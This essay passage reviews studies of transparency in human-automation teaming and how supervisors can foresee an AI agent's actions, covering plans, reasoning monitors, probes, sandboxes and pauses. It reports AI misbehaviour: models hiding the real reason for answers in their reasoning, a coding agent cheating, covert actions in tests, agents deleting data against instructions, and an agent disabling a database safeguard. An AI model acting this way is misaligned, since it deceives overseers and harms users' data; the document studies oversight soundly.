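*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) was an influential test of the model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions at each of the three transparency levels. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

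Participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found the system more usable as transparency increased. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. This was encouraging because earlier studies had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses. The design also suited transparency well, because a person who knows the commander's intent and can see the agent's reasons has a good chance of spotting a mismatch between them.

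Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, concluded from their research programme that task performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who had not developed the model, found less consistent results. They searched three databases for experiments published from 2000 to the start of 2021, and 17 of the 1,714 results met their criteria. In six of the 17, people judged an automated proposal. According to the review, transparency helped people use correct proposals and reject incorrect ones in three of these six. Results on response times were mixed, and one study found slower responses. The experiments varied too much in their methods and statistical reporting for the reviewers to combine their results into one estimate.

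Participants in 12 of the 17 studies were non-specialists, typically students or local residents. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176. Results from people who learned the task that day may not carry over to a pilot with 1,000 hours on one aircraft, who already has habits for where to look and a mental model of the system.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how transparency changes decisions. Students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each mission, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allowing for factors such as rain. An automated adviser recommended a vehicle and was right 80% of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the adviser gave to each consideration. The high-transparency display also showed the adviser's calculations, with the factors it had taken into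 account and their effect on each vehicle.

In the first experiment, 73 students accepted correct advice 92% of the time with high transparency and 88% with low. If about 40 of the 50 missions in each condition had correct advice, this gain is fewer than two missions. High transparency did not help the students reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. In the second experiment, 88 students decided faster with high transparency and again accepted more correct advice, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

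These two experiments were weaker than the group's earlier ones, so Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all six of their experiments on this task. On average, high transparency made people more accurate and faster, reduced the workload they reported, and increased their trust. But people became more accurate because they accepted correct advice more often, not because they rejected more incorrect advice, and they also became more inclined to agree with the advice.

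For a supervisor, this is a limited success. Reducing doubt about good advice is useful, because that doubt wastes time and can lead to worse choices. But a supervisor's particular job is to catch the system's mistakes, and transparency did not measurably help with that here. When the adviser overlooked a factor, its score was wrong, and often the only sign in the graph was a missing symbol. Participants had to notice that absence, like the pilots who lost the glideslope signal. A display that highlighted the omitted factors might do better, but the software would need an independent way to find them.

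Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants decide when to see the extra information, expecting that people who asked for it would pay more attention to it. Giving them the choice did not improve accuracy. Participants turned the information on for 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never used it. In the first, participants turned it on more often for missions they thought were harder, so people who mistook a difficult mission for an easy one would presumably have missed help they needed. Participants did not turn it on significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

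Another experiment from the same group, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the effect of explanatory information from that of the recommendation it accompanies. Recommendations made people faster and more accurate. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had predicted that it would help more without one. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely when they had no recommendation, but this did not lead to better choices. When they did have one, the information may mainly have reassured them about the software's choice.

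### More to read and more to watch

Chen and colleagues predicted that workload would rise, but it mostly has not. Only two of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found an increase. In one, eye tracking showed that people's gaze rested longer on the displays. In the other, participants rated the work as more physically demanding, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Most of the rest found no change, and a few found a reduction. However, Bond found that higher transparency overwhelmed participants in a fishing task without improving their performance or situation awareness. These results probably depend on how much time a task leaves for reading. A person comparing two plans can study an explanation, but the Lion Air first officer could hardly have taken in another screen.

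The clearest example of transparency getting in the way comes from Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear control room simulator. According to the review, two of the experiments covered automation of individual components. The researchers displayed the automation's activity beside the components it controlled and added spoken messages. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and found the work less complex. They rated their situation awareness higher only in the second experiment, where the messages reported why equipment had failed as well as which equipment it was. The messages in the first experiment reported only the failure.

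In the third experiment, one automated system started up the entire plant. Two extra displays showed the step in progress, past activity, alerts and the actions still to come, which is a good part of what Woods and Sarter wanted. But the operators' workload and situation awareness did not change, and they were no better at reaching their goals. They noticed fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

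Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators could not watch the plant and the automation at once. Moving the information onto the main displays might help, but the experiment also changed the kind of automation, so where the information appeared may not fully explain the result. Either way, information about the future did not help much when operators had to get it from an additional screen.

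Uncertainty is also difficult to display usefully. Chen and colleagues included it at level 3. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a test of an interface for managing unmanned vehicles, operators performed better when they could see uncertainty but seemed to find the interface less usable. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust any further. That may be fine, since the aim was for trust to match the system's reliability. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* found no gain in accuracy from showing how confident the automation was. A supervisor can tell from a confidence figure that the advice might be wrong, but not which part to check.

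### Did anyone measure projection?

Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is different from predicting what a system will do. A student may notice that the adviser left out the rain on this mission but have no idea when it will do so again. Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust, workload and usability, and Tatasciore and colleagues pooled similar measures. Neither reported a measure of projection, although the displays in both studies included level 3 information.

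The table compares the effects of greater transparency in five sets of results. A dash means that the review does not report that effect.

| Task | Decisions or performance | Trust | Workload | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles (Mercado and colleagues) | Better | Higher | No change | Not measured |
| Choosing one of two vehicles (six experiments pooled by Tatasciore and colleagues) | More accurate, but no better at rejecting wrong advice | Higher | Lower | Not measured |
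| Nuclear plant, automated components (two experiments) | Faster and better | – | Lower | – |
| Nuclear plant, automated start-up | No better overall, and worse at noticing deviations | – | No change | – |
| Watching a robot in a squad | Not measured | – | Longer looks at the display | **Better** |

Nine of the 17 experiments in the review measured situation awareness, a broader concept that includes projection. Some stopped the simulation to test what participants knew, while others asked participants to rate their own awareness. In a study of people planning missions for a helicopter working with drones, transparency improved test scores but not self-ratings. The review suggests that self-ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Improved self-ratings, such as those of the nuclear operators, are therefore weak evidence that anyone could predict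 better.

The review reports an improvement in projection specifically for only one experiment. Participants watched a robot move through an urban area. Their display showed the robot's surroundings, including hazards and constraints, and the uncertainties involved. They did better on both comprehension and projection. Other experiments with a similar robot found no effect on situation awareness. Participants in the successful experiment only had to watch, and the researchers did not test whether better projection would have led participants to step in sooner or more wisely.

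Another experiment came close to isolating the value of a forecast. Participants supervised a robot as it navigated a track. One version announced what it had perceived and what it was doing, such as that it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning to the other. The more transparent version added that it was turning to avoid a collision. This made no difference to situation awareness, unsurprisingly, since anyone who hears about the obstacle and the turn can guess the reason. A forecast is more likely to help when supervisors can't easily work it out themselves, for example when an aircraft is not going to level off as expected.

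Experiments with professionals are rarer but more relevant to the cockpit. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ships' navigators interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this kind of task affected situation awareness and performance but not workload, and concludes that it is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. Navigators are a good group to test because their job already involves predicting where other ships will be, and avoiding a collision also requires them to predict what the automated system will do.

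## What would let a supervisor project an AI agent?

A navigator who supervises a collision-avoidance system knows roughly what to expect from it, since it can only change the ship's course or speed. An AI agent's next action could be almost anything its software permits, and most of its actions don't matter much. Its supervisor mainly needs to predict the next action that would be harmful or hard to undo, early enough to change it.

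This is a stricter test than whether people like a display, trust it, or find mistakes with its help. Hardly any studies of agents have applied it, so most of the evidence is about related questions, such as whether people improved a plan or recognised a wrong result.

### Plans shown before the agent acts

Many agents can write out a plan and wait for the user to edit or approve it. The plan shows what the agent intends to do for the whole job before the agent starts work.

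He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent drafted a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table gives the share of correct results for the three tasks in which their involvement made a clear difference.

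| Task | No involvement | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan put two transactions into one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| The plan was sound and the agent usually followed it | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| The plan was sound, but the agent often picked the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

In the first task, the agent carried out only one of the two transactions, though a few people prevented this by editing the plan. In the second, editing made a perfect plan worse. People mostly trusted the plans, even flawed ones. Their trust matched the plan's quality in 75% to 97% of cases when the plan was sound, but in only 3% to 27% when it was flawed.

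The itinerary task matters most for projection because nobody could have found its error by reading the plan. "Select an itinerary" was a correct step, and the agent made its mistake when it selected one. A reader can in principle catch a missing step, a needless one or steps in the wrong order, which are the errors that *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) plants in AI plans for writing tasks.

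Software developers rely a good deal on plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in mid-2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Several planned carefully, splitting a job into small pieces so that the agent had fewer decisions to make alone. One had learned to do this after agents made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) kept the plan visible to the agent throughout the job for a similar reason. One of them called agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

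A plan helps a supervisor project what an agent will do if it lists each consequential action separately, in enough detail that the entry could prove wrong ("book the 9:40 flight" rather than "book a flight"), and if something holds the agent to the plan. Most plans give only a broad outline.

### Goals, limits and stopping conditions

An agent can also tell the supervisor what it thinks the goal is, what it will leave alone, and what would make it stop and ask. A passenger who hears the driver say "to the station, then" can correct a wrong destination immediately, even if the next few turns would have looked right. A stated goal helps answer "Why is it doing that?", and the limits and stopping conditions partly answer "What will it do next?" by ruling some actions out.

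One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of a developer who asks for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. If the agent first explained how it had interpreted the request, the developer could see the misunderstanding before the agent wrote any code. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* had agents interview them about missing details, or gave the same job to several agents and looked for disagreements.

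The evidence from experiments is indirect. In the web-browsing study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people recognised the most wrong answers when the display was a list of requirements and assumptions. But they saw the list after the agent had finished, when an estimated ticket price was already part of the answer. Some participants in the follow-up asked for a way to edit the list and have the agent act on the changes. This would make the list an aid to projection, but nobody has measured how well it would work.

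As Lemkin's freeze showed, a stated limit needs a mechanism to back it up. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes software that requires an agent to reach its target and leave certain protected facts in other applications unchanged. A separate program checks both by inspecting the applications afresh. A supervisor can then predict that a violation will be detected, which is useful but weaker than predicting that none will occur. Stopping conditions also need an independent check. "Stop if more than 100 records change" is a more reliable forecast if the database software, rather than the agent, counts the changes.

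### When the agent changes its approach

When an agent abandons one method for another, the switch resembles an indirect mode change, and its supervisor may still expect it to follow the old method. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from crude signs, such as an unusually long run or too many exchanges. One said that after half an hour or an hour the agent "starts doing random things", including things he had not asked for. Like the pilots who flew past their descent point, these developers learned about the change from its effects.

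Software could give earlier notice by comparing each action with the agreed plan, or another AI model could read the agent's record and flag decisions that need checking. Sun and colleagues tested models on records of programming sessions and found that they were not very good at flagging such decisions. They then wrote a program that sorts a record into requests, actions and responses and links related ones, without using a language model. With its output, seven of the eight monitoring models got better at identifying the decision that needed checking, and the average score rose from about 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1. The records also ended after the decision, so the models could only have spotted it after the agent had made it.

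Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex for five research tasks, with reviews before a plan ran and after material changes to it. That timing is better. A supervisor can act on a notice only if the agent waits for a reply.

Notices that the agent has changed its method also have to be rare. Agents switch methods constantly, mostly in harmless ways such as opening a different file, and a supervisor who gets a message each time will learn to dismiss them, as pilots do with nuisance alarms. A general warning that the agent makes mistakes can't replace these notices. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 39% of hidden defects before they had seen the agent's code visibly fail and 40% afterwards. A useful notice tells the supervisor what has changed and what that puts at risk, for example that the agent now intends to replace a file it had agreed only to read.

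### Summaries with the evidence attached

When an agent finishes, it can produce a summary that links each claim to the screenshot, file or command behind it. The summary mainly answers "What did it do?" and, if it lists assumptions, partly answers "Why did it do that?"

The last display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested was of this kind. It made people faster and more confident but not noticeably more accurate. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 with an ordinary log.

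The display's design probably explains some of this. Its green ticks followed the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The links made that account quicker to read but no more independent. A separate check of the result, as in *Task-State Governance*, would address that problem.

A supervisor cannot tell from even a good record of an agent's past actions what it will do next. They may know every file the agent changed today and have no idea which ones it will change tomorrow. But a summary can help with projection when the agent pauses mid-job between a trial run and the real one, because the supervisor can use the results of the trial to predict what the agent will do in the real run.

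### Written reasoning

The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer can also indicate its next action. An agent might write "the test still fails, so I'll remove the old table" and then issue the command to remove it. Of everything an agent produces, this text comes closest to answering all of Wiener's questions, though it may appear only a second before the action.

An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and other researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which shows that it used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have found a plausible argument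 for the answer that left out the actual reason the model chose it.

These hints were simple enough for a model to use without working anything out. When METR ran a similar test later in 2025 with clues that took several steps to decode, the models almost always discussed the clue. Reasoning seems to be most informative when the model needs it to do the task, as an agent planning a complicated series of actions often does. A supervisor can also predict the next step correctly from reasoning that leaves out its cause. For example, a supervisor who reads "I'll remove the old table" can object without knowing what prompted the plan.

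Few supervisors read an agent's reasoning as it appears, so developers have tried having another model read it. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor reading both the reasoning and the actions of a coding agent caught 95% of one type of cheating, while a monitor that saw only the actions caught 60%. They advised against training models on the content of their reasoning, because this can make the reasoning less informative. A monitor that reads reasoning could alert a person in time if it does so before the action runs and the system delays the action long enough for the person to respond.

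That advantage may not last. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, had become less monitorable, meaning that reading it reveals less about what the model is doing. A supervisor who relies on an older model's reasoning therefore can't assume that this will work with a newer one. Users already have doubts, and one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent is wrong about why it did something 10% of the time, but "very confident" regardless.

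### Reading the network itself

If the text is incomplete, researchers can look at the numerical activity inside the network as it works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced which internal features led to which others in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it had often activated candidate rhyme words before starting the line, and suppressing a candidate changed how the line ended. This is projection in a strict sense, because the researchers could see where the line was heading before the model had written it.

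The same research showed why internal evidence helps answer "Why did it do that?" When asked how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method. But its internal computation had estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another.

However, the method is far from practical for supervisors. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse, and a working agent may read thousands of pages.

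Probes take less computation. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one pattern of internal activity, such as the one that accompanies a deceptive answer. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that theirs caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests when set to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. They still considered this too weak to depend on as a defence. At that rate, false alarms would be a nuisance with an agent that takes thousands of steps a day.

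There is little evidence about whether methods that read a model's internal states help people. *Neural Transparency* showed users internal measurements of a chatbot's traits before they talked to it. They trusted the chatbot more, but the display did not change how they revised their instructions. Specialists can use these methods to answer narrow questions, and the methods could trigger a pause, but no study has shown an ordinary supervisor using them to foresee an agent's next action.

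### Making the agent easier to predict

All these proposals are meant to improve the supervisor's forecast of what an agent will do without changing the agent. Designers can also change the agent so that the supervisor has less to forecast.

The simplest way to make an agent's next actions easier to project is to limit what it can do. One of the developers in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues kept a list of things that the agent must never delete, while another had left every setting at its default. Others worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes can't affect anything important. When software enforces a restriction, a supervisor can rule out some actions before the job begins, with more certainty than any explanation could provide. Restrictions also save the supervisor's attention. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing its coding agent, Claude Code,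 had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, since most actions inside the sandbox no longer needed a person's approval.

Pausing before irreversible steps gives the supervisor time, which the other proposals often don't. Magentic-UI, the browsing agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, asks for approval before an action it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* describes another system, Morae, that pauses when the user has an important choice to make.

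Pauses also reduce the number of forecasts a supervisor has to get right. Suppose that only two steps of a 50-step job are consequential. A supervisor who is right about each step 95% of the time will rarely predict the whole job, but the chance of predicting both of those steps is

0.95² ≈ 0.90.

The 90% is optimistic, because consequential steps are probably harder to predict than routine ones. But the supervisor no longer needs to predict the other 48 steps.

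Pausing an agent so that a supervisor can review its actions does not ensure that the supervisor reviews them well. In the itinerary task, people who could check the agent's actions raised the success rate only from 6% to 23%. Yan's participants approved most of the overreaching actions they had asked to review. A request such as "Allow this command?" gives the supervisor time but doesn't help them predict the result. To do that, it would need to show what the command will change and whether anyone can reverse it.

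Developers can also train for consistency. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. In tests built to provoke covert actions, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement.

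If the lower rate of 0.4% held in ordinary use, a supervisor could always predict "nothing covert" and be wrong in only about one run in 250. But a supervisor who has seen 200 good runs may have stopped looking for a bad one. An agent can also be consistently wrong, and its mistake is easy to predict only for someone who has already noticed it. Richard and colleagues also recommend giving test results an expiry date, since an agent's memory can change its behaviour after the tests.

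### Seeing a problem and being able to steer

Woods and Sarter warned in 1998 that a supervisor who correctly predicts that an agent is about to do something foolish may still be "powerless to influence it in any way other than through manual takeover". Christoffersen and Woods use the term "directability" for the missing ability to steer a system's work without taking it over entirely.

Designers often offer an off switch as the remedy. Woods and Sarter object that this leaves only two options: the machine does the whole job without the person's knowledge, or the person does it without the machine's help. The handover usually happens when things are already going badly. They compare this arrangement to a colleague whose only offer is "either you do it or I'll do it", and report that it had worked poorly in aviation, space operations and electronic troubleshooting. Supervisors need intermediate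 options, such as specifying one part of the work in detail or making a broad correction and letting the machine carry on.

Talking to an agent in ordinary language is a less dependable way to do this than it looks. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent doesn't get back on track when he redirects it, so he has to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent feedback 254 times. Many evidently found it easier to pick the action than to explain what was wrong.

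Steering can work well for an expert with the right tools. *Task-State Governance* describes a system in which users revise the remaining steps of a plan while the completed steps stay fixed. One of the system's developers intervened in 26 tasks that the agent had failed on its own and improved the results of 23. The paper presents this as an upper limit, since few users know a system as well as the person who built it.

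The most basic form of steering is a reliable way to stop the agent. The researcher whose agent kept deleting her email did not have one. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on how the model interpreted her messages. Stopping can also leave a job half done, so a supervisor needs to know what state the work will be in and how to restore an earlier one.

### What the safeguards cost

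Reviewing all 50 steps of a job at 20 seconds each would take about 17 minutes, and the supervisor would have to be there throughout. Two careful reviews of three minutes each would take six minutes. But a single pause for review can hold up a job overnight if it comes after the supervisor has gone home.

Restrictions make an agent less capable. People use agents partly because agents find solutions that nobody listed, and a list of permitted commands may leave out the one needed to fix an unusual fault. An agent with no access to live data can't repair it. The supervisor also has to write the restrictions, and one developer in the interviews wondered at what point the hand-holding outweighs the benefit of using an agent.

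The attention that supervision takes is its least visible burden. In He and colleagues' experiment, editing plans made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating, and average plan quality fell slightly. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop examining requests after facing many of them. They suggest grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors in an agent's work to test whether the reviewer still notices them. They also point out that measuring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

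Supervisors already check work more closely when more is at stake. One developer in the interviews reads and approves every line of code that other people will depend on, while another lets an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Judging the stakes is harder when a job looks like a prototype but has one irreversible step.

### Two ways to repair a database

Suppose an online shop has 60,000 customer records, of which 4,000 are duplicates from a faulty import. Each of its 210,000 orders points to a customer record, and the database blocks the deletion of any customer who has orders. The supervisor asks a coding agent to remove the duplicates.

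In the first design, the agent has full access to the live database, shows a plan and prints a running log. In the second, it can read the live database but change only a copy. The supervisor and the agent have agreed that every order must still belong to a customer and that only duplicates may be deleted. Software requests approval before any change to the database's own rules, even on the copy.

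| Moment | Full access with a log | Restricted access with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | A plan to find the duplicates, delete them and check the result | The same plan, plus the agreed conditions |
| The database refuses the deletion | A line among hundreds in the log: the agent will switch off the rule that protects orders | A pause, with a notice that switching off the rule would leave 6,000 orders without a customer |
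| Just before live data changes | Nothing further, because the deletion runs seconds later | One script, with counts from its trial on the copy |
| Afterwards | A summary reporting that 4,000 duplicates are gone | Fresh counts from a separate program |

With the first design, the supervisor can correctly predict that the duplicates will disappear, but not that 6,000 orders will lose their customers. That information was in the log a few seconds beforehand, but only someone who happened to be reading that line and understood what the rule was for could have acted on it. The summary is accurate but doesn't mention the orders. To find out why they are stranded, the supervisor has to go back through the log.

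The second design doesn't make the agent's individual steps easier to foresee, but the agent may try five unexpected methods on the copy without doing harm. When it pauses, the supervisor can reply "move the orders to the remaining record first, then delete the duplicate", and the agent continues from where it was. The next consequential action is then a single script, which the supervisor chooses when to run. The trial provides a forecast of the script's effects: 56,000 customers, 210,000 orders, and no orders without a customer. After the Lemkin incident, Replit's chief executive said the company was making a similar change by automatically separating the development database from the live one.

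The forecast can still be wrong. Customers keep placing orders while the agent works, so the copy is soon out of date, and the supervisor should repeat the trial on fresh data just before the real run. The conditions also cover only what somebody thought to include. If two duplicate records have different addresses and the agent keeps the older one, every count will be correct but the parcels will go to the wrong house. A supervisor could catch this by comparing a few dozen merged records with the originals, which takes perhaps 15 minutes, but they would first have to suspect that addresses might be a problem.
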